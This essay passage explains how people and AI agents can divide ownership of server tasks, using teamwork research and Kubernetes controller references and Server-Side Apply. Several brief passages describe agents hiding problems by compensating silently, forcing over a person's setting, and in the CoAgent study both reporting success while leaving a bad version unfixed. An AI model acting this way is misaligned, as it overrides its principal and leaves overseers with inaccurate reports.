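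Some duties don't fit into any domain. Johnson and colleagues argue that joint activity creates obligations that hold even when nobody has assigned them, such as helping in certain situations and not taking more than a fair share of a limited resource. Neither Maria nor the agent owns the server's memory, but both should leave enough for the other's work. Similarly, no row of Maria's chart covered the old log files that were filling the disk, but whoever noticed them first should at least tell the other.

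### Dividing work by ability

Maria still has to decide who gets which domain. She could give each one to whoever is better at it. Early automation researchers did this with lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at", known as Fitts lists after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, object that people and machines cannot simply divide the work this way.

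One of their reasons is that automating a task changes the work that remains. They follow earlier researchers in calling the opposite belief the "substitution myth". Klein and colleagues compare automating a task to letting a five-year-old help with the dishes, where the parent washes less but has to supervise. Similarly, when the agent takes over updates, Maria has to read its reports. Another reason is that who is better suited to a task depends on the situation. The agent may be the better judge of how many copies of the application to run on an ordinary night, but not before a sale that only Maria knows about.

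The size of the task also affects how capable a machine appears. Johnson and colleagues note that nearly any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. An agent might install updates without help but still be unable to keep a server secure, which also involves deciding what to do when an update breaks the site.

Their alternative, *coactive design*, starts with how the parties depend on each other. Designers then give each party the abilities that the other needs from it. If Maria needs to know how an update is going, the agent must be able to report its progress. If she can help it choose between two updates, it must be able to take advice. Many of these dependencies are "soft": the work could go ahead without them but goes better with them. A warning that tonight's backup is running late is one example.

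Johnson and colleagues tested their ideas in a small pilot study. Twelve people, in teams of various sizes, searched nine rooms for colored blocks and delivered them in a set order. Players could see only the room they were in, but they could talk freely. The only two basic tasks were finding a block and delivering it, yet around 60% of the communication typically consisted of updates on progress and block locations. Players talked mostly about where blocks were and who would do what when the order was simple, but shifted mainly to progress updates as it became more complex.

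This fits the reboot case, where knowing who owned the backup was less useful than knowing whether it had finished. But the study was tiny, all the players were human, and it did not compare teams with and without fixed roles, so it gives no direct evidence that assigning work to owners is a mistake.

A good reply in favor of owners is that having a default saves effort. If nobody owned the backup, Maria and the agent would have to settle every evening who was going to make it. Klein and colleagues do not make this argument, but their account of the effort coordination takes supports it. Parties lose time waiting for each other, communicating at handovers, changing direction and working out which of several moving parts caused a fault. That is why a 400-meter relay typically uses four runners and not 24, even though 24 would be fresher. None of this research measures how much effort a default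 owner saves on a shared server.

The two positions are compatible. Johnson and colleagues call deciding who is doing what "insufficient" because people will always need to understand some of the activity. That criticism doesn't rule out a default owner who also keeps others informed. The owner also doesn't have to be the most capable party. The agent may write better backup scripts than Maria, but her existing backup job works, and keeping it avoids a handover.

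### Why an owner has to accept

So far Maria has made all the assignments. Promise theory, which began as a way to model CFEngine, a program for configuring computers, raises the question of whether she can. The theory's basic principle, according to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026), is that no agent can make a promise on behalf of another. An agent is any independent actor, including people and software. A *promise* is an agent's announcement of what it intends to do itself. An *imposition* is an attempt to make another agent cooperate, whether by command, trickery or force, and that agent may be unable or unwilling to comply.

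Burgess presents the principle as a fact about cause and effect, not a moral rule. Someone who throws a ball doesn't determine whether the other person catches it. Similarly, Maria's line "the agent renews the certificate" doesn't cause a renewal. She can bind only her own behavior, for example by promising not to renew the certificate herself. If she does that and the agent hasn't taken on the job, her promise makes it more likely that nobody renews the certificate.

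On this view, a complete entry for the certificate would contain the agent's promise to renew it and Maria's promise to leave renewals to the agent and report any problem she notices. Acceptance can also be partial. The agent might reply that it can renew the certificate but can't guarantee to do so on a particular date, because it runs only when someone starts it. That answer would be more useful to Maria than a simple yes, because it tells her she needs a scheduled job to start the agent.

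Burgess also argues that whoever depends on a service is responsible for making sure they get it, if necessary by accepting offers from several providers. He calls this the Downstream Principle. Taken literally, it could lead back to duplication, with Maria and the agent both renewing the certificate to be safe. In a milder version, Maria would leave the renewal to the agent and set an alarm that goes off ten days before the certificate expires, in case the agent fails.

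For some actions, Maria doesn't need the agent's acceptance, because she can instruct it or block its access. Klein and colleagues describe policies that a separate system enforces, so that even a faulty agent can't exempt itself. Maria could use such a policy to protect her backup job. But a restriction can't make the agent renew a certificate. For positive duties like this one, an explicit acceptance is valuable evidence that the agent has read the request and can carry it out, even if software doesn't accept anything in a meaningful sense. Burgess's paper discusses legal responsibility theoretically and doesn't test whether agents that accept a duty are more likely to perform it.

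### Handing over aloud

Two pilots who share flight controls risk each thinking the other is flying. Flight instructors teach a three-part exchange to prevent this. The pilot giving up the controls tells the other to take them, the second pilot replies that they have them, and the first confirms it. The first pilot keeps flying until the reply comes. The exchange works well because it is short, both pilots hear it, and each learns that the other has heard it, as Clark's second condition requires.

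It settles who is in control, but not what the new party needs to know. Klein and colleagues describe how this gap endangered a flight from Dallas/Fort Worth to Miami. The airline's dispatcher saw a line of thunderstorms ahead and arranged a new route with the captain and the air traffic control center then handling the flight. He then turned to the roughly 30 other aircraft he was responsible for. When the flight passed to the next center, its controllers rejected the new route and restored the original one. The captain agreed, assuming they knew about the storms, but they didn't have complete weather information for that area. Nobody told the dispatcher that his decision had been reversed. The aircraft became trapped behind the storms, circled until fuel ran low, and then flew through them to land.

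Everyone involved knew which center was responsible for the flight. What got lost was the reason for the route. If Maria decides to give the agent her nightly backup, she should therefore pass on her reasons too:

1. Maria tells the agent what she is handing over, from which night, what it is for, and why it runs at 02:50.
2. The agent describes the job in its own words and mentions anything it can't do.
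3. The agent makes a backup, and Maria checks that she can restore the site from it.
4. Maria cancels her own job, tells the agent, and changes the declaration.

The server will have two backups for a night or two, by design. Handing over a single software setting can be more exact, because some systems record who manages each setting.

### What an agent needs to keep its side

In 2004, Klein and colleagues thought that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into a Basic Compact. They expected future agents to resemble, at best, a young child on a team, taking language literally and missing nuance. Part of that forecast is now out of date, because agents built on language models can discuss a declaration, ask about an unclear term and explain their plans. But Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, observe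 that connecting agents and tools does not establish who is responsible for a subtask or what should happen when a participant can't meet an obligation. They recommend that the software coordinating agents track responsibilities and outstanding commitments as well as the progress of the work.

Klein and colleagues also drew up six challenges for making automation a "team player", a list they soon expanded to ten. Several bear directly on ownership:

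- **Entering a Basic Compact.** The agent should understand and accept its role, and signal when it is unable or unwilling to continue.
- **Being predictable.** It should make its status and next actions visible, so that Maria can see a reboot coming.
- **Negotiating goals.** It should be able to reconsider who does what when the situation changes.
- **Managing attention.** It should report what the other party needs to notice without burying it in trivial messages.
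- **Controlling costs.** It should keep the effort of coordinating low for everyone.

A flight simulator study shows what can happen when automation is hard to predict. Pilots entered altitude limits for an approach and then had to switch to a parallel runway. A human colleague would have known that the limits still applied, but the automation deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the display. Four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood the deletion, and 12 of the other 14 did so too late to keep the aircraft within the limits. Similarly, Maria might tell the agent not to restart the server during a sale, later give it a new update plan, and wrongly expect the restriction to still apply.

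Silent help can also hide a problem from the people who need to know about it. Aircraft automation can compensate for ice on a wing until it reaches the limit of its authority, and then the crew suddenly has to take over an aircraft they thought was fine. Similarly, an agent might delete old files every night to make room for Maria's backup. When it runs out of files to delete, she will discover a problem that is months old. Deference would have served her better, because it includes telling the owner about the problem.

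Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, turned this line of research into fourteen rules for designers. They reviewed 120 articles and drafted a set of rules, which eight practitioners tried out on five designs. Another thirteen practitioners then each used the revised rules to evaluate two technologies, and the researchers revised the rules again. The practitioners helped make the rules usable, but Jalaeian and colleagues acknowledge that the rules still need empirical evaluation.

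Two of the rules are that automation should show which mode it is in and let users predict what it will do next. A third, "Defer to People", requires that users can always take full control. Jalaeian and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 Max, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after its automation kept pushing the nose down while pilots fought to override it.

This rule is about who has the final say, whereas deferring to an owner is about who does the day-to-day work. Maria should be able to stop any update, even if the agent owns updates, but she should tell the agent when she does. Otherwise, it might reverse her change, as Reddit's package manager did.

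Researchers have also begun to measure how cooperative an agent seems to the people working with it. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) presents the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, a questionnaire based on joint activity theory. People use a scale from 1 to 6 to answer items such as whether the agent made clear what it wanted to achieve. A second questionnaire, the Teaming Perception Scale, measures the sense of being a team. The researchers tested the cooperativity scale in three studies with 409 participants in total, who played a card game, checked facts with a chatbot or used a route planner for electric cars. They left the teaming scale out of the route planner study because a planner has too little agency to count as a teammate.

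In the card game, 94 students played with another person, with a program following rules derived from human play, and with a program that had learned its own strategy. Average cooperativity scores were about 4.1 for the person, 3.7 for the rule-based program and 2.4 for the self-taught one. The researchers had predicted this order because they expected the self-taught program to be the hardest to understand. Answers were highly consistent across items, with an average reliability of 0.93 out of 1. However, participants learned whether each partner was human before they filled in the questionnaire, which may have influenced their ratings.

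Students' ratings of their own contributions, however, were 4.5 to 4.7 regardless of their partner. These ratings may be partly accurate, since the game forces players to cooperate, but Attig and colleagues also suspect that students tended to judge themselves favorably. Maria might similarly be sure she is keeping her side of a declaration she has half forgotten.

The scales could help a designer compare two versions of an agent, but they are less suited to checking a division of work. The interactions in all three studies were short, and the researchers have not yet linked the scores to objective results such as error rates. They also dropped an item about whether the partner realized that the two approached the goal differently, because it performed poorly. Maria could rate the agent highly in the same week its reboot ruined her backup. She would be more likely to find the problem by trying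 the Michigan exercise with the agent and adding a question about when each job runs.

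## One manager for each object in Kubernetes

Maria can ask the agent what it thinks its duties are, but ordinary programs can't answer such a question. Engineers who run many of them on one system have instead recorded which program owns what, and each program checks that record before it acts. Kubernetes has a well-documented record of this kind.

Kubernetes runs applications on a group of machines called a cluster. Each application runs in containers, which hold a program and the files it needs, and Kubernetes starts and stops containers in small groups called *pods*. A central program, the API server, keeps an entry, called an *object*, for every pod and every other item in the cluster. Many programs called controllers manage these objects, each handling one aspect of the cluster. The *ReplicaSet* controller, for example, keeps a chosen number of identical pods running. According to the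 Kubernetes documentation, several simple controllers are better than one large program, partly because controllers can fail.

### Controllers that fought over pods

A controller finds its pods by their labels, which are short tags such as "app: shop". Its *selector* specifies which labels to look for. Originally, a controller treated any pod with matching labels as its own. The Kubernetes documentation still describes this behavior for the ReplicationController, the predecessor of the ReplicaSet. A ReplicationController doesn't distinguish between pods it created and pods that somebody else created, so people can replace it without disturbing the running pods. But two controllers with overlapping selectors will both try to manage the same pods.

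In *If a replication controller contains all selectors of an existing controller*, Xia (2015) reported a problem with two controllers to Red Hat, which sells software based on Kubernetes. The first, test-a, was set to keep one pod with the label "a: b". The second, test-b, was set to keep one pod with both that label and the label "c: d". The log showed that test-b had created its pod, but the pod was gone. The pod also matched test-a's selector, so test-a presumably found one pod too many and deleted the newer one. Andy Goldstein closed the report the same day because the software was working as designed. He wrote that controllers with overlapping selectors "will fight with each other". Xia replied that people who create many objects easily forget which labels they have already used, and asked for a warning.

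Such fights could affect the whole cluster. gmarek's first draft of *ControllerRef proposal*, from May 2016, mentions "exploding memory" in the program that runs the built-in controllers. The fuller version by gmarek and enisoc, from February 2017, adds that fights could destabilize the API server or leave controllers hanging. A controller waiting for a notification about a pod could wait forever if the notification went to its rival. Some controllers had a tie-break that sent the notification to the oldest controller with a matching selector, but this failed when the rivals were of different types. In March 2017, enisoc published a test file with ten controllers of five types, all selecting the same label, to "drive a pre-1.6 cluster wild", implying that Kubernetes 1.6 could handle such conflicts.

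### What the record contains

The remedy was the *controller reference*, an entry on each object that names the one controller managing it. A reference to a ReplicaSet called web-a would include these fields:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| kind | ReplicaSet | The type of controller |
| name | web-a | Its name |
| uid | 5d0c… | An identifier that no other object has |
| controller | true | This owner is the manager |

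The identifier matters because names can be reused. If someone deletes web-a and creates another ReplicaSet with that name, the new one gets a new identifier, so it can't be mistaken for the old one. Reusing a name could also cause a problem for Maria if she replaced her agent but kept the name "server-agent" in her declaration. The entry would look valid even though the new agent had never accepted the work.

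Kubernetes uses the word "owner" more broadly than Maria would. Its *Owners and Dependents* page defines an owner as an object on which others depend, and an object can have several. Only an owner with "controller: true" manages the object, and an object can have at most one such owner. The API server enforces this limit with a *validator*, a check that rejects any change that would give an object a second controller reference. According to *Owner References*, from Cluster API, a project that manages whole clusters, a cluster owns its group of machines but isn't the group's controller, while the group controls the sets of machines below it.

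gmarek and enisoc chose to store the reference on the object itself. If the controllers kept it only in memory, a crash could reshuffle ownership across the cluster, and controllers running as separate programs couldn't read one another's lists. They also considered a central program that would assign all ownership, but rejected it because it would be hard to make it work for every kind of object that outside developers might invent.

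### The three laws

The 2017 proposal sets out three laws for controllers that manage collections of objects:

1. **Take ownership.** A controller adds its reference to everything it creates. It may also claim an object that has no controller reference.
2. **Don't interfere.** It doesn't edit, scale or delete an object that it doesn't own, except to claim one that is free.
3. **Don't share.** It doesn't count an object that it doesn't own toward its target, such as a number of running copies.

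Source code published by Kubernetes (2016) turns these laws into a short procedure, which a controller repeats for each object it might manage:

| Controller reference on the object | Do the labels match? | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Names another controller | Yes or no | Ignores the object |
| Names this controller | Yes | Keeps it |
| Names this controller | No | Releases it |
| None | Yes | Tries to claim it |
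| None | No | Ignores it |

The code checks for another manager before it compares labels, so a controller cannot claim a pod that already has another manager, even if the labels match.

The validator enforces only the limit of one manager per object. The laws "Don't interfere" and "Don't share" hold only if each controller's own code follows them. In February 2017, gmarek and enisoc's checklist listed the validator as finished and all seven types of controller as needing more work before they fully respected the reference. Even now, the API server doesn't refuse a deletion because the request comes from someone other than the manager, so anyone with permission to delete pods can delete one that a controller manages.

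### Adoption, release and deletion

An object without a controller reference is an *orphan*, and a controller *adopts* it by adding a reference to itself. Suppose two controllers, A and B, find the same orphaned pod at the same moment:

1. Each reads the pod's entry and finds no controller reference.
2. Each asks the API server to add its own reference.
3. The server accepts the request that arrives first, say A's.
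4. The validator rejects B's request, because the pod now has a manager.
5. B tries again later, finds A's reference and ignores the pod.

Unlike pilots handing over the controls, A and B never exchange a message. A single server accepts one claim and rejects the other with an error. A declaration in an ordinary text file has no such protection, so if Maria and the agent each add their name to the same line, whoever saves last may overwrite the other.

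A controller also releases pods whose labels stop matching its selector. Kubernetes' *ReplicaSet* documentation suggests using this for debugging. When an engineer changes the label on a misbehaving pod, the ReplicaSet releases it and starts a replacement, so the engineer can study the old pod without interference. Reddit's engineers had no equivalent way to take the autoscaler's configuration away from the package manager during their upgrade.

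Deleting an owner normally deletes its dependents too, which Kubernetes calls *cascading deletion*. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two ways to do this. In the background method, which is the default, Kubernetes deletes the owner immediately, and a cleanup program called the garbage collector deletes the dependents afterwards. In the foreground method, the owner stays visible until the dependents that block its deletion are gone. People can also choose to keep the dependents, which are then called orphans.

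That last option allows a handover. Someone deletes a ReplicaSet but keeps its pods, then creates a new ReplicaSet with the same selector, and the new ReplicaSet adopts the pods. The pods keep running, but nothing would replace one that crashed between the two steps. The new ReplicaSet does not update the adopted pods to match its own template, so it may end up managing an old version of the program. An agent that took over Maria's backup job could similarly inherit a script that leaves out the users' photographs.

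### Three pods, five pods and eight pods

A small calculation shows what the references change. Controllers A and B select the same label. A wants three pods and B wants five. Suppose that they take turns checking, and ignore the old tie-breaks. Without references, each counts every matching pod:

| Step | What happens | Pods afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A finds no pods and creates three | 3 |
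| 2 | B counts three and creates two | 5 |
| 3 | A counts five and deletes two | 3 |
| 4 | B counts three and creates two | 5 |

Steps 3 and 4 then repeat without end. The total would have to be three and five at once for both controllers to stop.

With references, A counts only the pods that name A, and B counts only those that name B. A creates three, B creates five, and both stop, leaving eight pods in the cluster.

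Users have seen this happen in practice. In *two kubernetes deployments with exactly the same pod labels*, Sorokin created two deployments that were identical except for their names. (A deployment manages ReplicaSets, which manage the pods.) Each asked for three pods, and Sorokin expected three in total but got six. Another user explained that owner references kept the two groups of pods apart. gmarek and enisoc had already noted that controllers with overlapping selectors might create additional objects after an upgrade because they would start following the "Don't share" rule.

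Whether eight pods are too many depends on what the controllers are for. If A runs an online shop and B runs its payment service, and somebody reused a label by mistake, eight is correct. If two colleagues each set up the same shop, and five pods are enough for its visitors, three are surplus. The references are the same in both cases, so you can't tell the cases apart from the references alone.

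They can also mislead people who look at a different record. Wang (2017), in *Duplicated resources on web confuse user which automatically increase replicas*, described two deployments with identical labels that each wanted four pods. The cluster correctly ran eight, but Red Hat's web console grouped pods by label. The deployments seemed to users to be adding pods by themselves, and the page got stuck so that nobody could scale either one. Developers fixed the console by grouping pods by owner reference.

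Exclusive ownership ended the conflict, but it can produce duplication, because neither controller counts the other's work. An agent that followed the three laws on Maria's server would leave her nightly backup alone. But it would count only its own backups, find none, and make a second backup.

Deference needs a further rule, which is that work done by the owner satisfies the need. The same numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose, hypothetically, that A and B each count all matching pods but delete only their own:

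| Step | What happens | A's pods | B's pods | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A creates three | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | B counts three and creates two | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | A counts five and deletes two of its own | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | B counts three and creates two | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 5 | A counts five and deletes its last one | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | B counts four and creates one | 0 | 5 | 5 |

A still counts more pods than its target, but it has none of its own left to delete, so both controllers stop. There are now five pods, the larger of the two targets, and all of them belong to B.

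The arrangement has a drawback, which may be one reason "Don't share" exists. If someone deletes B along with its pods, A has nothing running and must start three new pods. A's count would also be wrong if B's pods ran a different program. Counting someone else's work is safe only if the work meets the need and somebody notices when it stops. GitLab's staff relied on backups without either assurance.

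Maria could deal with both problems by describing in her declaration the evidence that her work is done. She might write that the nightly backup is hers, that a complete copy less than 26 hours old means the site has a backup, and that the agent should alert her if it can't find one. The agent would then have no reason to make its own copy on a normal night, and if the backup failed, it would message her instead of creating a second backup job.

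### Where controller references fall short

Overlapping selectors remain a user error. gmarek and enisoc wanted to stop the endless fighting, but they didn't try to make overlaps safe. They worried most about orphans that belong together, such as the pods of a database. If two controllers race to adopt them, each may adopt some, and splitting the group could corrupt or lose application data even though every pod would have exactly one manager. An agent and a person who claimed files one by one could split a backup in the same way, with one holding the database copy and the other the photographs.

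A ReplicaSet can also adopt pods that a person created by hand, and may then delete them. In an example from the ReplicaSet documentation, a ReplicaSet set to run three pods already has three when a user creates two more by hand, with labels that happen to match its selector. Because the new pods have no controller reference, the ReplicaSet adopts them, which brings its total to five, and immediately terminates both. If the user creates the two pods before the ReplicaSet, the ReplicaSet adopts them and creates only one more.

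A mistaken owner reference can also lead Kubernetes to delete an object. Users can set these references themselves, and an owner has to be in the same *namespace* (a named compartment of the cluster) as its dependent, unless the owner belongs to the cluster as a whole. Suppose a user creates a configuration object in the namespace "shop" and names a deployment in the namespace "tools" as its owner. Kubernetes treats that owner as absent, even though the deployment exists, and the garbage collector may delete the object. Recent versions report a warning but can still delete it.

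This happens because an owner reference both identifies who an object belongs to and ties the object's lifetime to its owner's. A declaration for Maria's server should keep the two separate. If the agent owns the backups and Maria later removes the agent, she will want to keep the backups.

References can also disappear. Cluster API tells developers to restore missing references because some tools, including the backup program Velero, may delete them. An object that comes back without its reference looks like an orphan.

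The controller reference also doesn't settle which of two installed *operators* should act. An operator is a controller built to run a particular application. For example, a team that wants the monitoring system Prometheus creates an object describing the server it needs, and the Prometheus operator builds that server. If two teams each install the operator, both copies may respond to the same request. Prometheus Operator's *Controller-ID Proposal* considers controller references and finds that they don't directly address this problem. They resolve conflicts between controllers whose selectors match the same pods, not between operators that respond to the same request.

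The developers have implemented a solution that borrows from an operator for the PostgreSQL database. An operator with an identifier handles only requests marked with that identifier, and an operator without one skips every marked request. Previously, teams could divide the work by limiting each operator to certain namespaces, but this required them to cooperate. The new method still needs some care because an operator installed without any settings will try to handle every unmarked request in the cluster.

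Kubernetes has added a similar mark for Jobs, which are tasks that run until they finish. A field called "managedBy" can assign a Job to an outside controller, and the built-in controller then skips that Job (Kubernetes, 2025). The field became generally available in December 2025. Its main use is to let one cluster accept Jobs and pass them to other clusters to run.

Kubernetes' design document *KEP-4368* describes two ways this can still go wrong. If a user misspells the controller's name, or nobody has installed that controller, the Job makes no progress and the only automatic notice is a line in a log. The declaration itself causes this problem, because it tells the one controller that could do the work to leave the Job alone. If an older version of Kubernetes ignores the field, two controllers may compete over the Job. Nobody can change the field once the Job exists, since a switch could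 leave pods running with no controller managing them.

Even when it is settled which controller manages a pod, controllers can still work against each other. *Kivi* (2023), a paper on verifying cluster management, describes three controllers caught in an endless cycle. The scheduler, which chooses machines for pods, favored a certain class of machine, while the descheduler, which removes badly placed pods, worked to spread them evenly. The descheduler evicted pods, the deployment controller replaced them, and the scheduler placed the replacements on the favored machines, starting the cycle again. This resembles Maria's backup and the agent's reboot, which conflicted across two domains.

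### What an AI agent can take from this

Before an agent changes a pod in a Kubernetes cluster, it can use the references to look up the pod's controller. If it deletes a surplus pod that belongs to a ReplicaSet, the ReplicaSet will start another, so it is more useful to find out who decides how many copies the ReplicaSet should run. Maria can copy the record's main features on other systems: it is stored on the thing it describes, identifies the manager exactly, and allows only one.

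The rule for orphans is much less suitable. Adoption makes sense in a cluster where controllers mark everything they create, because a missing reference then usually means nobody is in charge. Most files and scheduled jobs on Maria's server are unmarked, including the ones she depends on. An agent should therefore treat the owner of an unmarked item as unknown and ask before taking the item over.

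Kubernetes' *OwnerReference* also can't name a person directly, because it requires the kind, name and identifier of an object in the cluster. A ReplicaSet can therefore adopt pods that Maria made by hand. She could create an empty object to represent her and name it as the pods' controller. ReplicaSets would then not adopt her pods, but deleting the empty object would, by default, delete the pods too. A declaration shared by people and agents should be able to name a person directly.

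A controller also checks more dependably than an agent built on a language model. The controller runs the same few lines of code every time it considers a pod. The agent might forget to look, or might read the reference and decide that its own case is an exception. The success of the three laws in Kubernetes is good evidence that they can stop fights when every party follows them, but it is no evidence that an agent will follow them.

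A controller reference also stays in place if the controller's program stops working because, unlike a lease, it doesn't have to be renewed. The reference covers a whole object, which can be too coarse when people and agents change individual settings. If Maria sets a ReplicaSet to four copies and the agent sets it back to two, every pod has the right manager throughout, even though Maria and the agent disagree about the number of copies. Kubernetes records the managers of individual settings separately.

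## Owning and handing over a single setting

Suppose Maria moves her website to Kubernetes, where she sets the number of running copies and the agent sets how much memory each copy may use. Both settings belong to the same deployment, so a controller reference can't record this split, but a separate mechanism called Server-Side Apply can.

People usually change these settings by editing a file and *applying* it, which sends the new values to the API server. In the older form of apply, a tool on the person's computer works out what to change, with no record of who else relies on a value. LearnKube's *Server-side apply* (2026) gives an example in which a file set the number of copies to three, a different command raised it to five, and applying the unchanged file again reset it to three without a warning. Kubernetes' *KEP-555* (2018), the design document for the replacement, describes this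 kind of problem as "Alice applies something, then Bob applies something: surprise!"

Server-Side Apply moves the decision to the API server, which records a *field manager* for each setting (Kubernetes calls settings "fields"). The method has been stable since 2021, but the standard apply command still uses the older method by default. Helm, a popular installation tool, switched to Server-Side Apply for new installations with version 4 in November 2025.

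### Making a request

Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* describes what happens when a party applies a change:

1. The party gives its name, such as "maria" or "server-agent".
2. It sends only the settings it cares about. Leaving out a setting it has never managed has no effect, but leaving out one that it did manage gives up its claim.
3. The server compares each value with the record. If nobody else manages the setting, or the value is the same as the current one, the server records the party as a manager.
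4. If another manager holds the setting at a different value, the server refuses the request and names the setting and its manager.

Say Maria has applied four copies, and on a quiet Friday the agent applies two. The server refuses. The agent then has three ways out of the conflict:

| What the agent does | Copies | Managers of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the request again with a "force" option | 2 | The agent |
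| Removes the number from its own file | 4 | Maria |
| Changes its own file to four and applies it | 4 | Maria and the agent |

Forcing removes Maria from the record. She may not find out until she next applies her file and the server refuses her four.

Removing the number is closest to deference, but the agent still has to tell Maria if it thinks four copies are too many.

Sharing a setting doesn't change its value, but the server then rejects changes by either party. If Maria tries to raise the number to six before a sale, she has to force the change or wait for the agent to give up its share. An agent shouldn't share a setting just to get its request accepted. Sharing makes more sense when the agent depends on the value, which is close to how Kubernetes defines a field manager, which relies on the value and expects it not to change. An owner is slightly different because an owner also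 has to notice when the value ought to change.

### From three copies to an autoscaler

The Kubernetes documentation gives an example of a person handing over a setting to a program. A user applies a configuration file that deploys three copies of an application, then turns on an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies between one and ten according to how busy the processors are. The user now wants to delete the number from the file so that the file and the autoscaler don't set conflicting values.

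Deleting the line too early is dangerous. The autoscaler becomes a manager only when it first changes the number, which may take a while. If the user deletes the line and applies the file before then, nobody manages the number, and the server resets it to the default of one. A site that needed three copies then has to serve all its visitors from one. LearnKube produced the same drop with two managers that shared a number set to three. It stayed at three when one of them stopped managing it and fell to one when the other did.

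The simplest safe method is to leave the line in the file. Once the autoscaler has changed the number, the server refuses the user's next apply, and the refusal is the signal that the line can go. A user who doesn't want to wait can create a temporary manager to hold the number in the meantime. The documentation calls it "handover-to-hpa", after the autoscaler's full name, HorizontalPodAutoscaler:

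| Step | Copies | Managers of the number |
|---|---|---|
| Before the handover | 3 | The user |
| The user applies a second file, containing only the number, under the temporary name | 3 | The user and the temporary manager |
| The user deletes the line from the main file and applies it | 3 | The temporary manager |
| The autoscaler changes the number, say to five | 5 | The autoscaler |

The server then deletes the temporary manager's entry automatically. If the server rejects the second file because it conflicts with the autoscaler, the autoscaler has already taken over the setting, and the user can go straight to deleting the line.

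The general rule is that the old owner lets go only after the new owner, or a placeholder, has taken hold.

Maria could follow it to give the agent the fourth domain on her list, the number of running copies. The agent can take hold by itself, so she may not need a placeholder:

1. The agent applies four copies under its own name, so it and Maria share the number.
2. Maria checks the record, deletes the number from her file and applies the file.
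3. The agent, now the only manager, can lower the number to two on a quiet night.

If the agent tries to apply two copies before Maria gives up the setting, the server rejects the change. If Maria gives it up first and the agent isn't running, the site drops from four copies to one. To return the setting to Maria on Monday, she and the agent repeat the steps with their roles reversed. On a server without Kubernetes, they would have to keep to this order themselves, and Maria should find out beforehand what the application does when the line that sets the number is missing.

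A placeholder preserves a value but doesn't adjust it. If the autoscaler never starts working, the site stays at three copies no matter how many visitors arrive, even though the record still shows a manager. Maria should therefore check that the new owner has changed or confirmed the number before she considers the handover finished.

Two parties can both keep the setting at four without extra work, so this handover avoids the night or two of double work that Maria accepted when she handed over the backup.

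### Changes the server doesn't refuse

The server rejects conflicting changes only when they come through Server-Side Apply. Many tools use ordinary updates instead, which never fail because of a conflict. LearnKube used Server-Side Apply to set the number of copies to three, then changed it to five with an ordinary command. The server accepted the change and moved ownership to the tool that ran the command, without a warning.

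The autoscaler handover depends on this gap. According to LearnKube, the autoscaler changes the number with an ordinary update, so the temporary manager can't block it. But the agent could take over Maria's number the same way, perhaps without knowing it had skipped a check. She would probably notice only when she next applied her file. For ordinary updates, the record helps people discover a conflict afterwards but doesn't prevent it.

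*S-Bus* (2026), a paper on coordinating AI agents, finds that LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI, common frameworks for running several agents together, don't record who owns a piece of shared data. In its small test, four agents wrote to the same entry at once and silently overwrote each other in all 20 trials.

Conflicts can also go undetected when two parties use the same manager name. The standard command-line tool, kubectl, uses its own name as the manager unless the user chooses another. If Maria and the agent both use the default, the server records them as one party and reports no conflict. If the agent then applies a version of the file that leaves out the number of copies, the server treats this as the manager giving up that setting. Because no other manager owns it, Maria's four copies become one. The agent therefore needs its own manager name, which should be configured in advance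 so that the agent doesn't have to remember it.

The record is also easy to overlook because kubectl hides it by default. Ordinary updates can erase it, although the server ignores an empty list so that tools that don't support the record don't erase it by accident.

Some settings can't have separate managers for their parts. cert-manager, a program that obtains certificates for applications on Kubernetes, treats the list of domain names on a certificate as a single unit, so Maria can't own one name on the list while the agent owns another.

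Finally, two parties can cause a problem without touching the same setting. Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoAgent*, ran two AI agents on a Kubernetes cluster where a faulty update had left three applications on a bad version. One agent had to find and repair them. The other had to prepare a trial copy of one of the three, using whatever version that application was running:

1. The repair agent listed the applications that needed fixing.
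2. The other agent read the bad version number and created the trial copy from it.
3. The repair agent fixed the three applications on its list.

Both agents reported success, but the trial copy still had the bad version. The repair agent saw it in a final check and decided it wasn't part of the job. Field managers would not have caught this, since the agents changed different objects. The mistake came from what each agent had read and when, much like the reboot that interrupted Maria's backup.

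### How Strimzi and Kluctl handle conflicts

Strimzi is an operator that runs Kafka, a system for passing messages between programs. The project's original *Kubernetes Server Side Apply* proposal describes a loop between Strimzi and Kyverno, a tool that enforces rules across a cluster. One Kyverno rule adds a note to every object. Strimzi removed the note from its objects because it wasn't part of their intended state. The removal prompted Kyverno to add the note again, and the cycle repeated.

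The two programs conflicted because Strimzi managed everything on its objects, including a note it didn't use. They didn't need different values for the same setting. Server-Side Apply fixes this because Strimzi can now submit only its own settings and leave the note unchanged.

Strimzi introduced the method in version 0.48 as an option for five types of object, and in early 2026 the project announced that it planned to turn the method on by default. Cloudera's *Release notes* for a product built on the later Strimzi 1.0.1 list it as on by default and warn that people who edit Strimzi's objects by hand may run into conflicts.

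When Strimzi finds that someone else has changed one of its settings, it first tries to restore the value without force. If the server refuses, Strimzi logs the conflict and then forces the change. In the project's demonstration, a second party forced a wrong value into one of Strimzi's notes and added a separate note. At its next check, Strimzi restored the first note and left the second in place. People can learn about the conflict from the log, but by the time they read it, Strimzi has already overridden their change.

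This approach fails if both parties force the same setting. If Maria's deployment tool forced four copies and the agent forced two, the number of copies would switch at every check, and so would the recorded manager. The Strimzi proposal says such a loop is possible but likely to be rare, because operators should manage only their own settings.

Kluctl, a tool for deploying applications, makes a separate choice for each setting. In Kubernetes' *Live and let live with Kluctl and Server Side Apply*, its developer explains that the server's refusal lists every disputed setting and its manager in a form that a program can read. Kluctl then decides which conflicts to ignore and which to force, and tries again with the ignored settings left out:

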